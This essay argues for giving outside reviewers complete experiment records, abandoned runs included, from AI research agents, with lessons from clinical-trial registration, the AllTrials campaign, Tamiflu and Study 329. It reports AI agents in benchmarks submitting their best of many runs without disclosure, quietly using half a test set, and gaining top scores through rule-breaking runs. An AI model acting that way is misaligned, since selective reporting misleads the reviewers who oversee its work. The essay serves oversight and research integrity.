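# Complete experiment records, including abandoned runs, as a condition of outside review of AI-generated research

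## What a complete experiment record is and why missing runs mislead

An AI research agent is a language-model system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human help. The complete record of such a project consists of the code, a list of every run, and a step-by-step log of what the agent read, wrote and executed. A run is one execution of an experiment or analysis, and the record covers failed and abandoned runs as well as those that reach the paper. Some researchers want this material to go routinely to outside reviewers, meaning scientists, auditors, journals or regulators who do not work for the producer of the research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) recommends that journals and conferences require the full logs and the generated code with every paper that an AI system produces on its own.

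Suppose an AI company tells outsiders that a new training method makes its model less likely to deceive users. An agent tested 200 configurations, each specifying the data, code version, model, training settings (hyperparameters) and random seed for one run. The company reports only one of these runs, which cut the rate of deceptive answers by a third. The report of that run is accurate, but the outsiders cannot tell whether the other 199 runs gave similar reductions or none at all. How much they should believe the claim depends heavily on those missing results.

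### The forms of selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing which runs, outcomes or analyses to report based on their results, without disclosing that choice. Unlike fabrication, it can involve only true numbers. Omitting a run is not selective reporting if the result played no part in the decision, as when an agent drops a run because the disk filled up and would have dropped it whatever the score.

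Medicine has older terms for this. Training material from Cochrane (2021), a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, distinguishes missing studies from results that are missing within studies. A missing study is one that went unpublished because of its results. The equivalent for an agent is a whole project that the developer shelved after a disappointing result, which even a careful reading of the surviving reports will not reveal.

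Outcomes can go missing from a published study. Kirkham and colleagues, writing on bias in systematic reviews, quote a finding that trials whose internal documents showed no significant effect on the main outcome named in the protocol were either not reported in full or published with a different main outcome. Even a study that measures only one thing can produce many results to choose from. In an example from Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses*, a study measures pain on three scales at four time points, which already gives twelve results for pain.

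A record can also omit analyses, since the same data can be analyzed in many ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists opportunities for selective analysis and reporting in studies where AI agents are the experimental subjects. Researchers can decide after the fact how to average over runs, or remove runs under criteria they devised later. They can compute accuracy, win rate and several other metrics and report only the best, or run pilot experiments and never mention them.

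For AI research agents, the form of selective reporting that matters most is reporting the best of many seeds or methods. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so the same code with a new seed gives a somewhat different result. Luo and colleagues use the term post-hoc selection bias for the distortion that results from running many methods on the test set and reporting one that did well. Post-hoc selection means choosing which result to report after seeing the scores on which it will be judged. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from InnovationEval, a test of AI research agents by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents launched many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and disclosed the choice in passing or not at all. Without the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of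 the claimed improvement remained.

### How much the best of many runs overstates

Significance tests are the simplest case. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 1 in 20 chance of coming out "significant". If an agent runs 20 independent tests of non-existent effects, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%. A reviewer who knows there were 20 tests can ask for a stricter threshold (a crude correction is to divide 0.05 by 20), but a reviewer who sees only one test has no reason to.

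Benchmark scores behave in much the same way. Take 20 equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and score each on 1,000 test items. The standard error of one score, the typical size of its chance deviation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre. The best of the 20 methods therefore looks about 2.7 points better than it is, and a report that shows only this method will give its score as 72.7% when the true value is 70%. The bias grows slowly with the number of methods, reaching about 4.0 points at 200.

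*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a real example from an olympiad mathematics competition, in which one unchanged system was run 21 times on 50 problems. Its scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a mean of 39.3. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the system's usual performance by more than five percentage points. Part of the spread came from noise in shared hardware, but a reader who saw only the 42 would be misled whatever the cause.

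How much choosing the best seed inflates a score depends on the method. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports measurements on nearly 2,000 datasets, using the AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. For random forests, which make random choices during training, the best of 5 seeds overstated the AUC by 0.012 and the best of 100 by 0.026. For logistic regression, which reaches the same solution every time, the overstatement was zero for every number of seeds tested. A separate experiment in the same paper found an overstatement of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds, nearly three times the 0.016 found for ten seeds in the random-forest series. To work out how much to subtract from a reported score, a reviewer therefore needs the spread of the scores as well as the number of seeds.

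The 2.7-point bias in the worked example is probably too high for most real projects, because the calculation assumes that the 20 methods fail on different items. Real models tend to fail on the same ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. At 85% agreement, the bias of the best method in the worked example falls from 2.7 points to about 1.6. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity within large hyperparameter searches, which an agent's many runs often resemble.

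However, the example fixes the 20 methods in advance, whereas an agent usually reads each score before designing the next run. Mania and colleagues explain that if someone chooses k methods before looking at a test set of n items, the error grows in proportion to √(log k / n), but under adaptive choice it can reach the order of √(k / n). Going from 20 tries to 200 raises the first quantity by a third and more than triples the second. They also point out that replications with fresh test sets found little or no such overfitting after years of heavy reuse, so human researchers had not come near the worst case. It is unclear whether agents that push hard on a single score will stay as far below it.

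*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that agents' gains on the year of data they had tuned on shrank by two thirds on a later year, though a change in the data itself may explain part of that. The highest scores also came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules, so a top score may reflect a violation as well as good luck. Doing many runs is not a fault in itself, since telling two of the benchmark's agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A report that gives all of those runs is far better evidence than a single lucky run of each agent.

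### Why a list of runs does not list every choice

A project with only one run can still mislead a reviewer who has a full count of runs. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how in *The garden of forking paths*. Write y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices about which cases to exclude, which variables to use, and which comparison to test. In a pre-chosen analysis, the analyst fixes φ first and then computes the test T(y; φ). In "fishing", the analyst computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken are concerned with a case in between, T(y; φ(y)), where the analyst computes one test but would have computed another if the data had looked different.

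Their example is a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test set in the context of either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context matters. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher can also keep independents in the sample or drop them. Suppose the researcher looks at the data, notices the pattern among men, and runs only the test that now seems natural. Even though no other test was run, the true error rate is higher than the nominal 5%, because it depends on the whole procedure, including the tests the researcher would have run if the data had been different.

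Gelman and Loken argue that analyses researchers never ran can still undermine a p-value, because a p-value describes what would happen in hypothetical repetitions of the study. They concede that this reasoning is somewhat paradoxical. They also say that having many possible analyses does little damage when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

This limits what any record of past work can show. The list of runs for the mathematics study correctly shows one run. If an agent did the analysis, its log may show that it printed a breakdown by sex before choosing the test, which is useful to know, but the log cannot show what the agent would have done with a different breakdown. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, note that inspecting the data is enough to make an agent's choice of analysis depend on them, even if the agent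 isn't deliberately searching for favourable results. Their remedy is replay, which means running the same agent again on altered data to see whether it chooses the same analysis. Registration is a dated public entry, made before results exist, that states what a study will measure. It rules out alternative analyses only as far as it is specific.

### Five levels of record

"The record" can mean anything from a results table to terabytes of files. It helps to separate five levels, each of which normally includes everything in the levels above it.

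| Level | Contents | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported runs | The results in the paper | Whether the numbers are consistent with one another |
| Run ledger | One line per run: configuration, result, and fate (reported, discarded or crashed) | How many tries there were, and where the reported run ranks among them |
| Code and configurations | The programs and settings behind every run | Whether the code does what the paper claims, and whether a rerun gives the same result |
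| Trace logs | Everything the agent read, wrote, executed and received back, in order | What the agent had already seen when it made each choice |
| Saved model weights | The trained models themselves | How the models do on new tests |

The run ledger is the main defence against best-of-many reporting because it shows how many runs were tried and how much their results varied. It needs an identifier that links each number in the paper to a run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in agent-written papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values.

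A ledger doesn't show whether a run was sound. It may list an accuracy of 71% for a run that used half the test set, and Luo and colleagues found agents doing this kind of thing without mentioning it in the paper. A reviewer can detect it from the code. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) describes a system that keeps a full snapshot of the code, a runnable script, the predictions, a summary and the execution logs for every method an agent submits for scoring. A reviewer with these files can rerun a discarded method and see whether it was as bad as its score. Such a system would not keep a method that the agent gave up before scoring.

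Trace logs add the order of the agent's steps and its stated reasons for them. They can show that the agent chose its main metric after seeing the test scores, or the reason it gave for discarding a run. Luo and colleagues consider the logs better evidence of post-hoc selection and the code better evidence of test data leaking into training, and they warn that some misuse may never appear in the logs.

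The two levels also differ greatly in length. In one project from Kim and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open scientific problems, the agent had logged 60 training runs (12 configurations with 5 seeds each) by step 1,187 of its trace. Its log of attempts came to about 23 kilobytes, or a few thousand words. A reviewer can read that log in a morning, but the trace would take longer.

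Saved weights are also valuable because they allow a held-out test, an evaluation on data that neither the agent nor the selection process has used. If the company in the opening example hands over its weights and the model rarely answers fresh questions deceptively, the 199 missing runs matter much less to the claim that this model seldom deceives. They still matter to the claim that the training method works, because a method that succeeds once in 200 tries is poor even if the one success is real.

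*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a record that covers most of these levels. Its files are under version control and append-only, so the agent may add entries but not change old ones. The agent commits its plans before the experiments that use them. The record keeps the request, response and cost of each call to a language model, and marks whether each claim is exploratory. Digital fingerprints of the files make later alterations visible, and a single program regenerates the reported numbers without calling an AI system again. But the record covers only one project, so an outsider who had all of it would still not know how many related projects the same people had started and dropped.

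### What changes when an agent does the research

Agents make selective reporting easier because they can do many runs with little human effort. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, giving each agent three attempts per task and 100 optimization steps per attempt. That comes to 324 attempts and a budget of 32,400 steps for one study. A human team would get tired or run out of time long before that, and its members would probably remember how many things they had tried. An agent is limited by its computing budget, and a developer who dislikes the outcome can rerun the whole project overnight.

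The same agents are easier to observe than people. A scientist who tries a regression and closes the window leaves no record, while an agent works through commands and messages that software can save as they pass. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, advises teams to log everything. It includes an instruction telling the agent to write a new session log each time and never delete, overwrite or summarise an old one. The agent writes these logs itself, so they are weaker evidence than logs captured by the surrounding software, whose contents the agent doesn't choose.

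Few developers currently release such material. Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 autonomous research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but seeds or execution traces for only 38%.

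## Clinical-trial registration: counting every trial that was started

Medical researchers had a problem with missing studies long before AI agents existed, and registration was their main remedy. The company or university that initiates a trial (the sponsor) registers it in a public database. On ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, each entry gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations and recruitment status. It also names the primary outcome, which is the measurement meant to determine whether the treatment worked, and any secondary outcomes. The site keeps earlier versions of each entry, so a reader can see which outcomes the sponsor listed before the trial began, even if someone changed the entry later.

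The entry stays in the database however the trial turns out, even if it stops early. If the sponsor never publishes, anyone can find an entry with no results attached. Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015), in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, found that 905 of the 7,646 trials with posted results had ended early, 68% of them for reasons unrelated to the data collected so far, such as slow recruitment. So an abandoned trial is often not a failed one, and the same is presumably true of an agent's abandoned runs.

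### Who has to register

A 1997 US law created the registry. Researchers had a stronger reason to use it from 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) began requiring registration for publication in its members' journals. The committee defines a trial as any research project that assigns people in advance to an intervention or a comparison group to study cause and effect. *A Protocol for a Feasibility and Acceptability Study* repeats this definition for a dental-health project.

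The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) made it a legal duty to register many trials of drugs and devices and to post summary results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, enforces the Act. A Final Rule, in force since 18 January 2017, set out the details. Sponsors normally have one year after a trial's completion to post results, and the FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day if they don't. A February 2020 court ruling extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

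The law leaves out many clinical trials, though when the government released the rule, Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* described it as a requirement to disclose all of them. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists what the law does not cover, including first-stage (phase 1) drug trials, device feasibility studies and trials of behavioural treatments. ClinicalTrials.gov held about 500,000 studies in 2024, and the law did not require most of them to be registered.

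### What a full count revealed

The best-known evidence that a full count matters comes from FDA files. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to seek a drug's approval, so the files include trials that were never published in a journal. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared these files with the published literature on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and more than 12,000 patients. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their results.

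| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published | Positive as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| All | 74 | 51 | 48 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). Publication also made the drugs' effect look 32% larger overall.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extends the comparison to 105 trials. Sponsors published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones. Ten of the 25 published negative trials were reported as positive, in articles that left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. These ten were identified from the FDA's record of what each trial was meant to measure. A list of trials would not have been enough to identify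 them, since all ten had been published.

*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports from Turner's figures that no trial of fluoxetine or controlled-release paroxetine was missing from the literature. Even so, the effects of these two drugs were 10% and 11% smaller, respectively, in the FDA's data than in the journals. The paper also used funnel plots, a standard check for missing studies. These plot each study's effect against its precision and tend to look lopsided when small, disappointing studies are absent. The plots of the published trials did not look lopsided on visual inspection. Readers who had only the journals could not have worked out how much was missing.

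Trials that stop early are even more likely to go unpublished. Kasenda and colleagues (2014) followed 1,017 trials approved by six ethics committees in Germany, Switzerland and Canada. According to *Tracking the timely dissemination of clinical studies*, 25% of them stopped early, and 45% of those were published, compared with 66% of the completed trials. The gap was much wider in *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials*, where 7 of 57 discontinued trials (12%) were published, compared with 65 of 82 completed ones (79%).

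### Did registration change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

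Registration may have stopped researchers from picking their best outcome, and Kaplan and Irvin found some support for this. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, close to the old rate. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials had tougher comparisons, and found that about the same share used a placebo (64%, against 60% before).

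However, a before-and-after comparison can't prove what caused the change. Registration status and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

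Another reason for caution is that 12 of the 25 registered trials on their list were first funded before 1997, when the law creating the registry passed. Registration may have fixed the outcome measures of these trials before anyone saw the results, but probably not before the trials were under way. The finding about secondary outcomes is better evidence than the drop from 57% to 8%, because it does not rest on a comparison with trials from the 1970s and 1980s. It shows how many favorable results were available to choose from, though not how often earlier investigators had made such a choice.

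### Entries that nobody checks

A registered outcome protects readers only if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from its protocol (its detailed plan) if a pre-trial version was public, and otherwise from its registry entry. They counted a change of outcome as correct if the paper declared it.

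Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that calls for authors to declare such changes.

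COMPare measured whether outcomes had changed, but not whether the changes favoured the treatment. An earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials, which the reviewers thought was an underestimate. Checking was also slow, taking one to seven hours per trial.

Late registration weakens the protection further. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials from seven universities, all with main data collection completed between 2014 and 2017. Only 64% of the trials were registered before they started. Late registration still adds a trial to the count, but it doesn't show that the researchers chose the outcome before seeing data. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work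 reporting that some researchers also leave finished trials marked as "ongoing" so that no results fall due.

### Missing results and weak enforcement

Many sponsors miss the legal deadline for reporting results, and some never report them. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a 2026 reprint from the magazine Undark, cites an analysis in which 59% of the trials covered by the law missed the deadline. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by the law had reported no results at all. The figure is 21.5% on an independent tracker that the research-integrity specialist Nicholas DeVito helped build and now maintains.

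The two estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. FDA staff have to dig through each trial's files to find out, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting. This makes enforcement slow. As of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists no fine against any of the eight recipients of formal notices. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, received noncompliance letters in October.

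The few formal notices seem to work. The company Ocugen posted the results of a failed dry-eye trial within 30 days of receiving one, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. In March 2026 the FDA sent automated reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. DeVito welcomed the reminders in the Undark article but worried that they would be a one-off.

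Some trial results go unreported for reasons other than concealment. Tidmarsh, writing as head of the FDA's drug centre in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, said that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres, probably because the companies have departments for the job. Only 35% of the academic organisations in a 2018 survey had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Posted results are only summaries, so the AllTrials campaign also asked for the full reports behind them.

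### What would an AI research agent register?

Clinical trials are fairly easy to count because they are expensive, need approval from an ethics committee, and clearly start when the first patient enrols. Kasenda and colleagues could find discontinued trials in ethics committees' files, and Turner and colleagues could find negative ones in the FDA's. The researchers running those trials had to deal with these bodies before they knew their results. An AI agent can start a run in a minute without anyone outside the company knowing. A registry for agents therefore must define what counts as a start. It could count runs, hypotheses or projects.

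Registering every run would commit a company to very little, though it sounds the most thorough option. The company in the earlier example, which tried 200 configurations to make a model less deceptive, would have 200 entries. Software could write them, and the result would be a run ledger with dates. But the agent would see the result of run 57 before registering run 58, and could change its main metric in between. A reviewer who spent just ten minutes comparing each entry with the paper would need about 33 hours.

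Registering a hypothesis is closer to registering a trial's primary outcome. The company might register the claim that its method cuts the rate of deceptive answers on a named test by at least a fifth, averaged over ten seeds, and promise to report the result either way. The agent could still explore freely before registering. But an agent can easily generate hypotheses, so it could register 200 and publish the one that held up. Reviewers would need to see every hypothesis the company had registered on the subject.

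The company could also run the experiment in private, look at the result, then register the hypothesis and repeat the experiment. A drug company would have to pay for a second trial to do this, but an AI company might need only another night of computing. The registration date would be accurate, but it would prove very little about whether the hypothesis came before the result. The best protection is to have outsiders withhold the test data until after registration, so that the company can't learn the final score from a private run.

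Registering projects would reveal shelved lines of research, but one entry may cover thousands of runs, and a company can split or merge projects to suit itself. The FDA's difficulties suggest choosing a boundary that a computer can check. For example, a project could become registrable once it has used a set amount of computing time, which the company or its cloud provider has to meter anyway.

The most workable arrangement is probably to register large projects when they start, register the hypotheses behind the main claims before the final test, and record individual runs in an automatic ledger. When a run stops, the ledger should record the reason immediately, since a reason supplied months later is hard to check. Journals could refuse papers that lack these entries, as the medical editors did in 2005, but that would not constrain a company that announces its results on its own website.

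## AllTrials and the release of full clinical study reports

A clinical study report is the full report of a drug trial that a company prepares for regulators. It describes the trial's methods, analyses, results and recorded harms, often over thousands of pages, whereas a journal article may have ten. For a long time, outsiders rarely saw these reports. Cochrane, The BMJ, the charity Sense about Science and others launched the AllTrials campaign in January 2013, partly to change that. The campaign attracted 95,000 individual supporters and 750 organisations, most of them patient groups, according to Lane in *Supporting AllTrials to encourage the registration and reporting of all clinical trials*.

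### What AllTrials asked for

The campaign's plan divides information about a trial into four levels: that the trial took place, a summary of its results, a full account of its methods and results, and the data on each patient. AllTrials wanted the first three and stated that it was not calling for the public release of patient data. It wanted sponsors to register a trial before recruiting the first patient and post a summary of results within a year of the trial's completion. It also wanted the same information about past trials of any treatment still in use, since doctors were still relying on that evidence.

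AllTrials demanded full reports only from sponsors who wrote them anyway, for a marketing application or any other purpose. University researchers could meet the demand with a document that followed a standard 25-item checklist. Companies could black out the line-by-line patient data. They could also black out narrative accounts of individual patients' side effects if they gave those accounts to researchers on reasonable request. The drug company GSK had committed to publishing all its reports without the patient data, and Roche to providing its reports on demand.

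### Tamiflu: eight trials that nobody outside could check

Roche sells oseltamivir (Tamiflu), a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Much of the case for the drug rested on a 2003 article in which Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten Roche trials. They concluded that the drug cut hospital admissions by 59% and complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia by 55%. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in a journal.

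Cochrane's reviewers at first relied on these pooled figures. In 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi asked how they could vouch for eight trials they had never seen. The reviewers asked Kaiser's group for the data, and the group referred them to Roche. Roche offered data if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement, but they declined. Their December 2009 update left out the eight trials and dropped the earlier conclusion about complications. Roche then promised the full reports but sent only parts of them.

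MDedge, a medical news site, describes a four-year campaign by the reviewers and The BMJ's editors to get the rest of the reports. They also pressed GSK, which makes the similar drug zanamivir (Relenza). The reviewers received the reports in late 2013.

The resulting review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on 107 clinical study reports. Its formal analysis covered 20 trials of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants and 26 trials of zanamivir with 14,628. *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), a companion article in The BMJ, puts the average oseltamivir report at about 1,300 pages. At that length, the reports for the 20 oseltamivir trials would total about 26,000 pages.

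Jefferson and colleagues found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but did not significantly reduce hospital admissions. The drug seemed to prevent about one case of pneumonia per 100 patients, but nobody had verified those diagnoses, and the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. About one extra adult had nausea for every 28 treated, and about one extra vomited for every 22.

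The reviewers needed to know how the doctors in the eight trials had diagnosed pneumonia, and that information was in the full clinical study reports. A registry would not have helped much, because Kaiser's article had already revealed that the trials existed and had included their results in its totals.

The release didn't end the argument about oseltamivir. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend both drugs, according to a timeline kept by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM). *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports general agreement that oseltamivir shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people, though Cochrane's reviewers and Roche-sponsored investigators still disagreed about how it does so. The same article notes that no randomised trials can be pooled to measure the drug's effect on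 severe outcomes, while observational studies suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients. Roche's trials were not designed to measure that effect, so even their complete record couldn't settle the question.

### Study 329: a published trial with the wrong conclusions

Problems can also occur in trials that are publicly known, as in Study 329. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) against an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. Keller and colleagues published the trial in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the article from a summary of the final study report. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported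 data on paroxetine in children.

In 2013 a group of researchers proposed "restoring invisible and abandoned trials" (RIAT), a scheme in which outsiders would write up abandoned or misreported trials if the sponsor would not. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, applied it to the paroxetine trial, following the original protocol. GSK had already put the clinical study report on its website. The team also wanted the case report forms, on which clinicians had recorded what happened to each patient.

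After long correspondence, GSK gave the team access to about 77,000 pages of these forms, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The researchers needed about 1,000 hours to read the forms of 93 patients (34% of the total), or nearly 11 hours per patient. Their paper went through seven drafts over a year at The BMJ before it appeared in September 2015.

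The new conclusions contradicted the old ones on both benefit and harm. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo, according to MDedge. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20). Neither drug beat the placebo on any outcome named in the protocol. The benefits reported in the 2001 article came from measures that Keller's group had added later. Le Noury and colleagues also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine and more heart problems among those on imipramine.

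Anyone with the protocol could have spotted the added measures, as COMPare did for other trials, but uncovering the harms required more detailed records. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the forms allowed the team to reclassify events that the company had filed under milder labels, such as "mood lability" for what the team judged to be suicidality. The team also found adverse events on the forms that nobody had copied into the company's database, so even the clinical study report was incomplete.

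The team chose the 85 patients who had dropped out and eight others who, according to the study report, had become suicidal. Choosing these 93 rather than a random sample was a sensible way to look for harm with limited time. But if patients drop out more often on a drug than on a placebo, searching the dropouts' forms will tend to find more extra events for the drug. The forms are therefore better evidence that the company misclassified events than of exactly how much riskier paroxetine was.

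In *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) rejected the reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues. They said they had added the measures before anyone knew which patients were taking which drug, because specialists had come to doubt that the main scale worked well for young people. Le Noury and colleagues had found no document from the time that gave a scientific reason for the change. A dated registry entry would have shown when the measures were added.

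### How much did companies ask to withhold?

In both cases the reviewers depended on the companies' cooperation. For many newer drugs, reviewers don't need it. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to market a drug.

Companies must anonymise patients' data before publication. They may also ask to black out commercially confidential information, which EMA defines as non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. Companies must justify each request, and EMA decides. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the results for the first year.

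| Commercial redactions in the first year | Companies proposed | EMA accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications affected, out of 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents affected, out of 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Individual claims | 454 | 109 (24%) |

The accepted redactions affected 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or about 0.01%. Of the 345 claims that EMA rejected, 216 lacked sufficient justification and 172, about half, concerned information that was already public (a claim could fail on more than one ground). EMA accepted claims about details of laboratory methods, plans for future development, contracts with suppliers and the exact composition of a product.

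These figures strongly suggest that companies will claim more secrecy than they can defend when nobody checks their claims. They leave out the redactions that protect patients, so they don't show that published reports are 99.99% intact. Companies choose how to anonymise a report, and EMA acknowledges that the method can make the report unsuitable for further analysis. The policy covers only clinical documents, not the manufacturing files, where a company is likely to have more secrets. An AI company's logs may mix results and trade secrets more closely than a trial report does, so the share of justified redactions could be higher.

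### The companies' case, and the court's answer

The most familiar reason drug companies gave for keeping reports confidential was that competitors would exploit them. PTC Therapeutics sued EMA over its decision to give another company a clinical study report on Translarna, a muscular dystrophy drug. PTC told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *EMA data transparency regulation upheld in ‘landmark rulings’* (2018), that disclosure could weaken its commercial protection. MSD's animal-health arm brought a similar case over toxicology reports. Both companies argued that EMA should presume entire reports to be confidential.

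The EU's General Court dismissed both claims in 2018. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the higher court, then sided with the companies, but the judges disagreed with him (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that EMA may presume a category of documents is confidential but doesn't have to, and can examine each document instead. A company that objects must explain, before EMA decides, how releasing particular passages would cause concrete and reasonably foreseeable harm. PTC had not identified such passages, and its general warning that someone might misuse the data wasn't enough.

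The worry about competitors has some basis. In 2025, the pharmaceutical industry made 336 of the 732 requests that EMA received for documents, while academics and research institutes made 137, according to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025*. A rival may learn from a report how to design its own trial. However, EU law gives the maker of a new drug a period of data exclusivity, during which generic manufacturers cannot rely on its trial data to get approval. This protects much of the maker's investment even if the report is public.

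Privacy is a harder problem. Matt Bennett of PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, warned that the disclosures AllTrials had recommended "could risk patient privacy" and lead to fewer trials and new medicines. AllTrials had never asked for patient data to be public, but researchers found the misfiled suicidal events in Study 329 because they saw such data. Publishing redacted reports and giving qualified researchers controlled access to the rest, as AllTrials proposed for side-effect narratives, seems a reasonable compromise. The remote desktop in Study 329 shows that the way researchers get access matters a great deal.

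Companies also fear misleading reanalysis. A hostile analyst with thousands of pages can search for a bad result, as a company can for a good one. Le Noury and colleagues limited their own freedom to do this by following the trial's protocol for their main outcomes. Giving a second team access would be a better safeguard than secrecy, because that team could check the reanalysis against the same forms. Researchers who pool trials can also measure how much a disputed trial affects their results. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined how older trials with serious data-quality problems influenced its estimates.

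### The policy in 2025 and 2026

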